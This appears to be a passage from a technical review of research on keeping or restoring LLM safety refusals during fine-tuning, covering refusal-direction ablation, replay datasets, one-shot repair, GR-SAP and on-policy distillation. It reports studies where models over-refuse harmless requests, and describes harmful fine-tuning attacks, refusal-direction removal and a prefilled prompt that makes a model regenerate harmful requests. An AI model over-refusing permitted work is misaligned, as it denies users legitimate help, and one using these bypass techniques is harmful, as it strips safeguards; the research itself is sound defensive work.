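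### Why the internal "refusal direction" does not predict ASR

A user with the weights might hope to monitor a model's safety through its internal activations. Earlier research by Arditi and others gave some support for this. They averaged a model's activations over harmful requests, subtracted the average over harmless ones, and called the difference the refusal direction. Removing that direction nearly eliminated refusals of harmful requests in 13 open models. This might suggest that fine-tuning is safe as long as the direction does not change.

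Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the direction through training using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are perpendicular. On Mistral, the similarity to the released model's direction was 0.976 after logit matching, 0.737 after task training alone and 0.718 after training with supplied answers. The last two values are almost equal, but the corresponding ASRs were 69.6% and 1.0%. Similarity doesn't distinguish between these outcomes because both a loss of refusals and a large gain in refusals can rotate the direction away from the released model's. It is at best a measure of retention, and the logit-matched model, which preserved the direction best, still complied with 46.7% of harmful requests.

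Training can also greatly reduce the direction's effect on refusals. Removing the direction eliminated 69% of refusals on a set of 60 harmful prompts in the released Llama and 71% after logit matching. After training with supplied answers, removing it eliminated only 6%, even though Ruellan and Benavides-Prado recalculated the direction for the new model. That model refused nearly everything harmful through some mechanism that the extracted direction did not capture. They looked at one layer per model, so another layer or another direction might account for the refusals. Either way, a user who monitored only this direction would have learned very little about the model's behavior.

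### How refusals spread to harmless requests

Researchers have known since at least 2023 that adding safety data can make a model refuse harmless requests. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues measured this effect in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023). They started from pretrained models with no safety training, so there was no earlier safety behavior to retain, and mixed between 100 and 2,000 safety examples into 20,000 ordinary instructions. The safety examples paired harmful questions from a public Anthropic dataset with answers written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, most of them refusals.

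Between 500 and 1,000 safety examples substantially reduced harmful answers and hardly changed scores on standard benchmarks. With 2,000 examples, the model gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless test prompts taken from an early version of XSTest. Those 2,000 examples were 9% of the training data, the same share as in the Queen Mary experiment. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their data lacked harmless requests that look dangerous. Models whose safety examples were phrased as questions ("How do I...?") complied more often with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to...") than models whose examples were phrased as instructions.

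The problem persists in newer models. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that the same kind of training made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B resist over 90% of harmful prompts but also refuse more than 20% of harmless ones that sounded toxic. The paper's explanation is that a training step on one prompt also changes the model's response to other prompts, and changes it more when the model represents the two prompts similarly. The model represents harmful prompts and their harmless lookalikes very similarly, so learning to refuse harmful prompts also makes it more likely to refuse the lookalikes.

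*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) explains this by the wording of harmful requests, which contain innocent phrases alongside the dangerous ones. A model trained to refuse the whole request can learn to treat the innocent phrases as reasons to refuse. For instance, if many of the harmful examples ask for a "step-by-step guide", the model might also refuse a request for a step-by-step guide to baking bread.

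The most direct remedy for false refusals is to train on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers, and this seems to weaken safety only moderately. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a smaller Llama. The mixture recovered a meaningful share of the lost willingness to answer but raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 2 to 6 points. Changing the answers may also help. *Refuse without Refusal* reports that training only on the reasons for declining a request reduces false refusals while safety stays comparable.

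### Which outside examples, and how few

Whether replay helps at all can depend on which public dataset is used. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same Mistral and Llama models, along with Qwen2.5-7B, on seven ordinary tasks. For every 100 task examples, they added one safety example from one of two public datasets, BeaverTails or Aegis. They chose the safety examples either at random or with their own selection method. The table shows the average ASR over the seven tasks.

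| Safety examples added | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2 | 19.1 | 78.8 |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2 | 50.1 | 88.3 |
| BeaverTails, selected | 13.7 | 12.3 | 62.4 |
| Aegis, random | 7.5 | 13.8 | 37.8 |
| Aegis, selected | 4.3 | 4.6 | 30.0 |

Adding random examples from BeaverTails left all three models less safe than adding none. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues attribute this to noise in the data. This is plausible, because BeaverTails includes harmful answers as well as safe ones, and Alssum and colleagues used it as their source of harmful training examples. An outsider who trains a model on a "safety dataset" without reading it could make the model less safe.

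The selection method runs each harmful request through the released model, then uses the model's activations to score how strongly the model's own answer and the dataset's refusal each resemble a refusal. It selects for training the examples where the model's answer scores furthest below the dataset's refusal. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did nearly the reverse, discarding every harmful request that the released model failed to refuse.

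In a simpler test that attached the same refusal sentence to every request, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found that requests the model had answered lowered ASR more than requests it had already refused. The Queen Mary results show that already-refused requests can also work very well, at least when they carry enough weight in the loss. Selecting for the largest gap may conflict with the developer's objective, because it treats every disagreement between the model and the dataset as a flaw in the model, though some may be answers the developer meant to allow. Here too, lower ASR generally came with more over-refusal in tests on mathematics training.

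*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) claims that one example can fully restore a model's safety. The method repairs a model after fine-tuning instead of protecting it during fine-tuning. It trains the damaged model for ten passes on a single harmful request paired with a refusal. The request they chose was "How can I bypass system security checks?"

They chose it from 256 candidates as the example that best brought the repaired model's output probabilities close to the released model's on harmful requests and to the fine-tuned model's on the customer's task, measured by KL divergence. Computing this takes the weights of both models, but the resulting example seems to transfer. Examples with refusals written by different models worked about equally well, so a user who can't run the search could reuse a published example.

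The measured repair is large. The following ASRs are for models fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples and then repaired.

| Model | As released | After harmful fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

The method worked equally well after 1,000 harmful examples, and task scores fell by a few tenths of a point at most. It also brought GPT-4.1's ASR from 12.4% back to zero after harmless training on database queries, although OpenAI's service required at least ten examples. The example's content mattered. On Llama-2, a general request like the one about security checks brought ASR to zero, while a request about malware left it at 16.4%.

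Zhang, He and colleagues explain this by comparing gradients. The gradient from one refusal example overlaps heavily with the average gradient from the whole candidate set, and most of its strength lies in a few directions in weight space. Different refusal examples therefore change the weights in nearly the same way, so one is enough.

The same finding is a reason to worry about over-refusal. If a refusal about security checks pushes the model in the same direction as a refusal about bombs, the two may share little more than a general tendency to refuse. The results in the table fit this reading. All three repaired models complied with fewer harmful requests than their released versions did, much as supplied answers overshot the released model's behavior in the Queen Mary experiment.

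Zhang, He and colleagues ran no over-refusal benchmark, so it is unknown whether their repaired models refuse more harmless requests. In a related experiment, they changed the weights directly along the safety directions, and the model rejected many harmless requests when the change was too strong. Their main evaluation used the 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues wrote and 520 from a similar set called AdvBench, together with tests of task performance and general ability. A similar evaluation would have missed the over-refusal in Mistral trained on supplied answers, which complied with 1.0% of HarmBench requests and none of AdvBench's and kept its task scores, but refused 66.4% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-hard. Until somebody runs OR-Bench-hard on the repaired models, the evidence supports the claim that one example can restore refusals, but not that it restores the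 released model's judgment about when to refuse.

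## Having the model regenerate its own safety data: GR-SAP

The Queen Mary experiment used logits from the released model and prompts from a public dataset. Fang and colleagues, at Rice University and Stony Brook University, get the prompts from the released model as well. Their method, Generative Replay for Safety Alignment Preservation (GR-SAP), has the model write the kind of requests it learned to refuse, collects its answers, and mixes the pairs into training on the new task. They call these pairs a reliable proxy for the developer's unpublished data. If they are right, anyone with the weights can generate a substitute for that data in a few minutes.

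### From generated digits to extracted training data

The idea comes from image classification. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay*, trained two networks side by side: a solver that classifies images and a generator that learns to imitate them. When a new task arrives, the generator produces imitations of the old images, the old solver labels them, and a new solver trains on the mixture. If r is the share of the loss given to replay, the new solver minimizes

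(1 − r) · L_task + r · L_replay,

where L_replay measures how far its answers on the generated images differ from the old solver's. On handwritten digits this kept nearly all of the earlier performance, while random noise labeled by the old solver did not help. Generated images also improved LwF, which forgot the old task when it used only the new task's images but kept most of its accuracy with imitations of the old ones.

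Shin and colleagues argue that only the generator's quality limits the method. But their generator learned from the old images while those were still available, and an updating party never has the safety data to train one. A language model offers a way around this because it already generates text and its developer trained it on the missing data.

To get the data out of the model, *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal* (2024) shows it a few old or handwritten examples and has it produce more. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Magpie*, found that no examples are necessary. They gave Llama-3-Instruct only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model wrote a plausible user request. They then sent the request back to the model in the normal way to get an answer. This method works even for models not trained to predict the user's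 side of the conversation. Xu and colleagues guess that such models still retain an implicit memory of the requests from training.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, checked how much of this text is real training data. They used OLMo 2, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) whose training data are public. They drew a million samples from the 13-billion-parameter version and searched its supervised fine-tuning data for the closest match to each. Many samples were near copies, such as a multiple-choice arithmetic question with the same numbers but different wrong answers. Comparing the texts by meaning found at least ten times as many near copies as comparing them character by character.

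However, the model reproduced some training examples much more closely than others, especially those with many variants or with similar text in pretraining. Barbero and colleagues then trained a pretrained OLMo 2 7B on about 930,000 extracted examples. On most benchmarks, it matched a model trained on the original data, but it scored 50.3% on instruction following, compared with 66.2% for the other model. They suspect that the extracted data contained too few instruction-following examples. None of their benchmarks measured refusals.

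A model also produces little safety data unprompted, so anyone who wants such data has to ask for it. Xu and colleagues found that less than 1% of their data might contain harmful requests or answers.

### How GR-SAP builds and uses its data

GR-SAP works in five steps:

1. **Requests.** The prompt tells the model that it refused a specific request on some topic and asks it to repeat the request. It also supplies the first words of the model's reply, "Sure, the specific request is", and an opening quotation mark, so the model's most natural continuation is a harmful request. Fang and colleagues used 38 topics, from animal abuse to copyright, and sampled 512 times for each, which gives 19,456 raw requests.
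2. **Filtering.** A small language model scores how predictable each request is, and the most and least predictable 5% go. Two further filters remove near duplicates and requests that have little to do with their topic.
3. **Answers.** The released model answers each remaining request as if a user had sent it.
4. **Revision.** WildGuard, a guard model from Ai2, labels each answer safe or unsafe. When it finds an unsafe one, the released model sees the request again with a note that it is harmful and an instruction to refuse. The refusal replaces the original answer.
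5. **Mixing.** Safety examples make up 10% of the training set and replace task examples, so the total stays the same. For GSM8K, that means about 717 of 7,168 examples. Where there are enough revised answers, they make up half of the safety examples, although WildGuard typically flagged fewer than 10% of the answers.

The first four steps took about 13 minutes on one H100 GPU, and a user can reuse the data for later tasks. To use the method, the user must control the exact text the model receives, including the start of its reply. Users of open-weight models have that control, but Barbero and colleagues point out that providers of closed models normally enforce their own conversation format.

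### What the theorems say about missing requests

Fang and colleagues support their claim with a theorem about the distance between the original and the synthetic data. Let D_s be the distribution of requests in the developer's safety data, and μ_s(y | x) the probability of answer y to request x in those data. The synthetic requests have a distribution D̂, and the released model answers them with probabilities P_θ(y | x). Then

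KL(original ‖ synthetic) = KL(D_s ‖ D̂) + E[KL(μ_s(· | x) ‖ P_θ(· | x))],

where E is an average over the developer's requests. The proof is short. The probability of a pair is the probability of the request times the probability of the answer given that request. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which leaves one term for the requests (the query shift) and one for the answers (the response mismatch).

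Suppose 10% of the developer's requests are of a rare kind, such as harmful requests disguised as fiction, but only 1% of the synthetic ones are, and the data are otherwise the same. The query shift is

0.10 · ln(0.10 / 0.01) + 0.90 · ln(0.90 / 0.99) ≈ 0.230 − 0.086 ≈ 0.14 nats,

a nat being the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. If the synthetic data contain no requests of this kind, the first fraction has a zero underneath and the query shift is infinite.

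Infinite divergence doesn't mean that safety behavior must collapse. A second theorem, which Fang and colleagues take from *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, limits the safety gap G_s. This is how much worse the fine-tuned model predicts the developer's answers than an ideal model would:

G_s = O(1/λ) + O(TV(D̂, D_s)) + O(response mismatch).

λ is again the weight on safety examples, and the O notation hides constants that are unknown for real models. TV is total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the example, TV is 0.09 when the rare kind shrinks to 1% and 0.10 when it disappears, so losing the last few examples hardly changes the bound. But the gap is an average over all requests, so a model could stop refusing the rare kind altogether and still look acceptable on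 average.

Some experimental evidence supports the answer terms. *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* reports a test that used an instruction dataset with answers by GPT-4 to represent the developer's data. Two substitutes for that dataset had identical requests, and the one with GPT-4's answers preserved the original behavior better than the one with an older model's answers. However, the test used general instructions and measured prediction error, not refusals.

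Neither theorem shows that the mismatches are small in practice. Fang and colleagues call the response mismatch negligible because language models have strong representational power, but a model that could represent the developer's answers may not have learned all of them. Their revision step also makes the claim hard to defend. Revision is needed only if the answers that WildGuard flags are failures of safety training, as they say, and in that case the released model departs from the developer's intentions on those requests. The first theorem also assumes that every answer comes from P_θ, so it no longer describes the training data once revision has replaced some of the released model's answers.

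### The one test against the true safety data

Fang and colleagues could compare synthetic safety data with the original for only one model in the study, OLMo 2. For the original data, they used the three parts of its instruction data that deal with safety, mixed in at the same 10%. They fine-tuned on five tasks (two sets of mathematics problems, two of everyday reasoning and one of medical questions) and ran everything three times. They measured harm as the share of answers that WildGuard labels unsafe, averaged over four public sets of test requests. The table shows the average of this measure over the five tasks, except in the first row, which shows the released models.

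| Safety examples mixed in | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.60 | 3.73 | 12.39 | 37.25 |
| None | 0.95 | 6.28 | 16.41 | 45.54 |
| Original data | 0.60 | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| Aegis | 2.53 | 3.62 | 11.78 | 12.81 |
| BeaverTails | 14.01 | 31.60 | 42.21 | 43.42 |
| GR-SAP | 0.50 | 0.58 | 10.70 | 13.68 |

On OLMo 2, using the original data kept harm at exactly its level before fine-tuning, and GR-SAP did slightly better. The difference is about as large as the variation between runs, so it is fair to call them tied. That is a good result for GR-SAP, since it doesn't use the original data.

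This was an easy test, though, because fine-tuning without any safety examples raised harm by only 0.35 points, which left little damage to prevent. The checkpoint had also received only supervised fine-tuning, so the original examples contained everything it had learned in its safety stage. Llama 3's developer then trained Llama 3 on human preferences, which requests and answers alone can't fully record.

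Fang and colleagues also measured how closely the synthetic data resemble the original. They used MAUVE, which scores two collections of text from 0 to 1, where higher means more similar. GR-SAP's data scored 0.455 for requests and 0.646 for answers, while three public safety datasets averaged 0.293 for requests and 0.244 for answers. The synthetic data are closer to the original, especially in their answers, which makes sense because the model learned to answer from the original data.

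They conclude from these scores that the query shift is minimal, but 0.455 is far below 1. MAUVE's absolute values depend on a scaling factor that the experimenter chooses, so comparing scores between datasets is more informative than any single score. A collection can also resemble another overall but lack a rare kind of request, which makes the query shift infinite.

### Public data on the other models

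BeaverTails worked very badly as safety data on three of the four models, as random examples from it had for Zhang, Zhou and colleagues. Its harmful answers can't fully explain this, because Fang and colleagues had removed every pair labeled unsafe, and harm on Llama 3 still rose to five times the level without safety examples.

This may be because of how the dataset defines "safe". *CourtGuard* (2026) notes that BeaverTails labels the question and answer together, so a pair with a harmful question counts as safe if the answer neutralizes the risk. Some of the remaining pairs may therefore show a model responding harmlessly to a dangerous question, and training on them could teach a model to engage with questions it used to refuse. The labels are also unreliable for borderline pairs. *BeaverTails* (2023) reports that annotators agreed on the safety label only about 82% of the time.

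Aegis was much better, and on Mistral it narrowly beat GR-SAP, 12.81% to 13.68%. The Aegis average varied by about three points between runs, so this too is effectively a tie. Aegis could still plausibly suit that model, because *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier Mistral model wrote most of the dataset's answers, while a Google model added 5,200 refusals. On Qwen2.5, GR-SAP's lead of about one point over Aegis is also within the noise. GR-SAP clearly beat Aegis only on Llama 3 and on OLMo 2, where Aegis did more harm than adding nothing.

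With GR-SAP, accuracy on the new task usually changed by less than a point. The exception was Mistral, whose average fell from 82.4% to 73.1% on WinoGrande, a test of pronoun resolution, and from 56.9% to 52.7% on the medical questions. Its WinoGrande accuracy varied by more than eight points between runs, so one bad run may account for much of the drop, but a user who trains only once could get a run like that.

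Fang and colleagues tried synthetic data shares of up to 30% on OLMo 2 and Llama 3. Harm usually fell as the share rose to 10%, then increased at higher shares. For Llama 3 trained on GSM8K, the rate of unsafe answers to WildJailbreak requests went from 0.86% at a 10% share to 8.07% at 30%. The second theorem does not predict this increase, because λ rises from 0.11 to 0.43 and the term 1/λ shrinks to about a quarter of its size. Fang and colleagues suggest that too much auxiliary data adds noise. Another possibility is that there were too few revised refusals. At 30%, the GSM8K run would need over 1,000 of them to make up half the safety examples, and if there were fewer, the model's unrevised answers would fill the gap.

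### Where Llama 3's improvement came from

GR-SAP cut harm on Llama 3 from 6.28% to 0.58%. Fang and colleagues also trained on the data from each stage of processing, and those results suggest a different explanation for the drop, which at first looks like the best evidence that self-generated data can replace the developer's.

| Safety examples mixed in | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 6.28 |
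| Raw self-generated data | 0.55 | 5.91 |
| After filtering the requests | 0.57 | 5.99 |
| Filtered, unsafe answers removed | 0.55 | 4.99 |
| Filtered, unsafe answers revised | 0.50 | 0.58 |

On OLMo 2, the raw data accounted for nearly all of the benefit. The model almost never complied with harmful requests, so its own responses were already the right ones to train on. For this model, the claim that GR-SAP replaced the missing data holds up.

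On Llama 3, the raw data lowered the harm rate by 0.37 points, less than the variation between runs. This did not return the model to its rate of 3.73% before fine-tuning, which is all that retention would require. Removing the answers that WildGuard flagged helped a little. Nearly all the improvement came from replacing those answers with refusals, which contradicted Llama 3's own responses.

This makes GR-SAP on Llama 3 mostly new safety training. The model wrote the refusals in its own words, but WildGuard's labels determined which requests needed one, and those labels reflect WildGuard's own policy. Rao, Han and colleagues (*WildGuard*, 2024) trained it on 13 categories of risk and used GPT-4 to check many of the training labels. GPT-4 agreed with human annotators 82% of the time on whether an answer was harmful, and the annotators agreed only moderately with one another.

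One of the requests Llama 3 generated was for a vivid description of a murder scene to help with a crime novel, and Llama 3 agreed to write it. Fang and colleagues present this as a failure of safety training. But Meta may well have wanted its model to help novelists, and if so, a revised answer would teach the model to refuse something its developer meant to allow.

Ai2 developed both OLMo 2 and the guard, WildGuard. OLMo 2's safety training included WildJailbreak, which Ai2 released together with WildGuard, and a dataset from WildGuard's own training data. WildGuard's judgments are therefore probably closer to the objective behind OLMo 2 than to Meta's, Alibaba's or Mistral's. That would make an outside guard least likely to change the policy on OLMo 2, the only one of these models with public safety data.

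Fang and colleagues regard the extra safety as an advantage because a user can improve a weak model instead of preserving its faults. Many deployers would agree in the case of Mistral, whose rate of unsafe answers fell from 37.25% at release to 13.68%. But like the supplied answers in the Queen Mary experiment, the method changed the model's safety policy rather than retaining it.

### The guard as judge, and the missing over-refusal test

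WildGuard also produced the harm scores in both tables. Training therefore targeted answers that WildGuard labels harmful, and the scores count how many of those remained. This overlap probably didn't create the large improvement on Llama 3, since almost any judge would label a plain refusal safe. But the scores leave out harmful answers that WildGuard routinely misses, because those answers would go through revision unchanged and then be labeled safe in the test.

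The appendix compares WildGuard with Meta's Llama-Guard-3-8B, but only on the four models before fine-tuning. Both guards rank the models in the same order, but the share of answers they flag as harmful differs considerably. For Mistral, the average is 37.25% with WildGuard and 23.60% with Llama Guard. On the BeaverTails test requests, WildGuard flagged 31.38% of Mistral's answers and Llama Guard flagged 8.90%. A user who chose Llama Guard instead would have revised different answers, and perhaps many fewer.

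Fang and colleagues measured harm and task accuracy but not over-refusal, which harm scores can't show. Rao and colleagues also trained WildGuard to detect refusals, so testing for over-refusal would have needed only a set of harmless requests such as XSTest. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) includes this test of its own method.

There is good reason to expect a problem, because GR-SAP prompts the model only for requests that it refused. Harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones should therefore be rare in the synthetic data, while WildJailbreak and WildGuard's training data both include them with helpful answers. In the terms of the first theorem, the share of such requests in the synthetic data may be close to zero, and none of the harm scores would reveal this. A user could prompt the model for harmless lookalikes in the same way and add its answers to the mixture, but Fang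 and colleagues did not try this.

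## Restoring lost behavior from the earlier model: Thinking Machines' company assistant

An updating party can also let a model lose earlier behavior and then restore it, using the released model as the reference. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by Kevin Lu from October 2025, describes doing this for an assistant that needed knowledge of the company's internal documents. The company started from Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, but did not have Alibaba's training data.

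The experiment measured instruction following and did not measure safety, but developers teach both after pretraining, so the same repair might work for refusals.

### Background answers from the released model

Thinking Machines tested the model with questions about the internal documents and with IF-eval, which measures whether a model follows verifiable instructions such as a word limit. Qwen3-8B scored 18% on the document questions and 85% on IF-eval. Training it on the documents alone raised the document score to 43% but lowered the IF-eval score to 45%.

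The company had no original data to replay, so it took prompts from Tulu 3, a public collection of chats and instructions, and had Qwen3-8B answer them. When these answers made up 30% of the training data, the model scored 36% on the documents and 79% on IF-eval. No proportion of these answers brought IF-eval back to 85%, even when the model trained on nothing else. With LoRA, the model learned less from the documents and still lost instruction-following ability. Answers from the larger Qwen3-32B preserved chat ability less well than Qwen3-8B's own, so a stronger model isn't necessarily a better source of answers.

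### How on-policy distillation works

The company then added a second stage, on-policy distillation, in which the model being trained (the student) writes the answers and another model (the teacher) scores them. The teacher was the untouched Qwen3-8B. Each training step has three parts:

1. The student answers a Tulu 3 prompt.
2. The teacher reads that answer and computes the probability it would have given each token at that point.
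3. Each token earns a reward of log p_teacher − log p_student, and a reinforcement learning update makes tokens with high rewards more likely and tokens with low rewards less likely.

Maximizing this reward minimizes the reverse KL divergence,

KL(student ‖ teacher) = E[log p_student − log p_teacher],

where E is an average over tokens the student writes.

Suppose the teacher refuses a harmful request with probability 0.95 and the student with probability 0.60, and treat refusing and complying as the only options. A refusal by the student earns ln(0.95/0.60) ≈ 0.46, while compliance earns ln(0.05/0.40) ≈ −2.08. The reverse KL is therefore

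0.60 × (−0.46) + 0.40 × 2.08 ≈ 0.56 nats.

Like logit matching, the method stops pushing once the student also refuses 95% of the time.

Forward KL compares the same two models but, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, averages over samples from the target, here the teacher. In the example, it is 0.95 × 0.46 − 0.05 × 2.08 ≈ 0.33 nats. Fine-tuning on answers the teacher wrote in advance minimizes forward KL. This training shows the student what the teacher would say but rarely evaluates the unsafe answers the student has started to give.

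Reverse KL is less effective when the damage is severe, because the student hardly ever produces a refusal to reinforce. If the student's probability of refusing has fallen to 0.001, the reverse KL gradient toward refusal is only about a sixtieth as strong as at 0.60, while the forward KL gradient is nearly three times as strong. Thinking Machines says more generally that reverse KL works within what the student can already produce, while supervised fine-tuning can add what is missing.

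Scoring takes little compute because the teacher makes only one pass over each answer and partial answers are enough. But the updating party needs the teacher's probabilities for text another model wrote, and control of the training loop, which Tinker offers but most other hosted services don't.

### How much behavior came back

| Model | Documents | IF-eval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B as released | 18% | 85% |
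| After documents only | 43% | 45% |
| After 70% documents, 30% background chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation recovered four of the six points that the mixed training had lost on IF-eval. The document score also rose by five points, although the distillation prompts were unrelated to the documents. But background answers accounted for most of the difference between 45% and 83% on IF-eval. The company reported no result for distilling the model trained on documents alone.

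In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) tested that harder case. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three tasks without background chat data, then applied Thinking Machines' repair with general-purpose prompts. The table shows IF-eval scores, with their own method in the last row.

| Training | Science questions | Tool use | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
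| As released | 74.3 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 35.3 | 49.8 | 56.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then distillation | 52.9 | 59.1 | 67.6 |
| Self-distillation fine-tuning | 66.8 | 71.9 | 72.3 |

The repair recovered between 38% and 62% of the loss and hardly changed scores on the new tasks. It might recover more with other settings, since Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues chose these based on performance on the new task.

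Their alternative prevents much of the damage. The teacher is a copy of the model that sees each training question with a worked answer in its prompt. The student sees only the question and writes its own answer, and training moves its token probabilities toward the teacher's. The model scored 70.2% on the science questions, compared with 66.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, but training took about 2.5 times the computation and four times as long. The method depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its prompt, and a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with it than with ordinary fine-tuning.

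This method may fail to preserve refusals because the teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. A frozen teacher gave stable training but worse results on the new task. With a moving teacher, the released model is no longer a fixed reference, so if the student gradually stops refusing, the teacher may too. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues did not test for this with a refusal benchmark.

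### Why answers sampled in advance preserve less

Thinking Machines also had Qwen3-32B answer Tulu 3 prompts and then fine-tuned the same model on those answers. Every practical learning rate lowered its IF-eval score, even though on average the model has nothing to learn from such data.

The company's tentative explanation is that any finite batch differs by chance from the model's true distribution. If a model refuses 95% of the time, a batch of ten answers has about a 60% chance of containing only refusals, and training on such a batch would make the model refuse more often. Once training changes the weights, the stored answers no longer come from the current model, and errors can accumulate. On-policy distillation avoids the first problem because the reward is zero wherever the student and teacher assign the same probabilities, whichever token the student samples.

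In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern when models learned new tasks. They compared reinforcement learning, which samples new answers at every step, with fine-tuning on correct answers that the initial model had written beforehand. After Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct trained on general-knowledge questions, its average score on other tasks fell by 34.6 points with the stored answers and 0.3 points with reinforcement learning. Removing the penalty for moving away from the initial model made little difference in most runs, which suggests that the fresh samples limited the loss.

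Sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data was enough to prevent most of the forgetting. This lower-compute version needs only sampled text, so a customer fine-tuning a hosted model could imitate it if the provider allowed repeated training of the same model. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) similarly reports that, in self-distillation, fine-tuning on the teacher's stored answers caused more forgetting than on-policy training.

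These results seem to contradict the common intuition that reverse KL might cause more forgetting than forward KL because it tends to concentrate a model on one kind of answer. Chen and colleagues found that reverse KL did cause more forgetting in a simulation where the model was a single bell curve that had to move from old behavior to new. When the model had two curves, one for each behavior, reverse KL moved the new curve and left the old one largely alone, while forward KL took probability from the old one. Reverse KL's advantage shrank when the new behavior was far from anything the model already did.

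*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proposes that the distance a model moves during fine-tuning determines how much it forgets, where distance is the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on prompts from the new task. In a small image experiment, this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 58% for a measure of weight change like the one EWC uses. In language models, it explained 71%. Supervised training could beat reinforcement learning in the image experiment if the labels were chosen to minimize the divergence.

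It is doubtful that the relationship holds for refusals. If it did, an updating party could estimate the damage without any safety data. *RL's Razor* tested general abilities, and Chen and colleagues found a weaker relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 and some cases where a larger divergence came with less forgetting. Their retention tests included two safety datasets, but they averaged the results with those for other abilities, so the effect on refusals is not visible. Bach and colleagues' KL penalty, which directly discouraged divergence, also did little to preserve refusals.

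### Experiments that measured refusals

Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, used the released model to restore refusals. They first fine-tuned three models on database queries mixed with 1,500 harmful examples from BeaverTails. During the repair, the released model was the teacher for harmful prompts, and the damaged model was the teacher for database prompts so that the student would keep its new skill. The table shows the ASR on 700 other BeaverTails prompts, with each model using its normal chat format.

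| Model | As released | After harmful fine-tuning | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.7 | 62.1 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3 | 61.6 | 7.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.4 | 63.3 | 5.3 |

Database accuracy stayed within two points of its level before the repair. For Llama-2, 250 harmful prompts and 1,250 database examples were enough.

This is good evidence that the released model can restore refusals, but weaker evidence for on-policy sampling. Despite the paper's title, the published algorithm has no step in which the student writes answers. It matches the teachers' probabilities on stored examples using forward KL, so it is closer to the logit matching in the Queen Mary experiment. The harmful prompts for the attack, the repair and the test all came from one dataset, and Guo and colleagues did not measure over-refusal.

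They report that the repaired Llama-2 was still vulnerable to a change in prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds a user's message. Its ASR rose from 2.4% in the normal chat format to 19.7% in a minimal one. But the released Llama-2 had an ASR of 18.6% in the minimal format, so the repair restored the original behavior almost exactly, including this weakness.

Using the wrong format during the repair did more harm. When Guo and colleagues repaired Llama-2 in the minimal format, its attack success rate in the normal chat format remained at 35.6%. Using more than four times as much data lowered it only to 26.0%. An updating party should therefore repair the model in the format its users will use.

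*Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) directly compares the two kinds of sampling on safety. It distilled a 1.7-billion-parameter model with safety built into its pretraining into an ordinary model of the same size, then fine-tuned the result on GSM8K. This fine-tuning raised the attack success rate less in models distilled on-policy than in models trained on the teacher's answers, which were sometimes even less robust than models given ordinary safety training. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) likewise found that fine-tuning on a teacher's recorded refusals made the students less safe. The first experiment strengthened a model before task training instead of repairing it afterwards, but it suggests that the benefit of on-policy sampling extends to refusals.

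Other work uses self-distillation to add safety behavior. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Erichson and Dong (2026) gave a frozen copy of a model extra safety context and had it score the model's own answers. This balanced safety and reasoning better than training on fixed answers from the frozen copy, with gains of up to 8.85 points on the smallest models.

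*PolicyAlign* (2026) gives the teacher a written safety policy. The trained model still answered 88.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, more than models trained with competing methods. A written policy replaces the developer's missing objective with the updating party's own. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) warns that pressure toward safety can also make a model's answers less expressive.

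### Which prompts to use

On-policy distillation needs only prompts, not stored answers, but the teacher can't correct behavior that the prompts never elicit. Thinking Machines normally used 64 prompts per batch, so if 1% of prompts called for a refusal, the average batch would contain fewer than one. The company describes Tulu 3 as a broad chat dataset and does not report how many of its prompts a safe model should refuse. To restore refusals, an updating party would do better to add harmful prompts and harmless prompts that resemble them, either taken from public datasets or generated by the released model.

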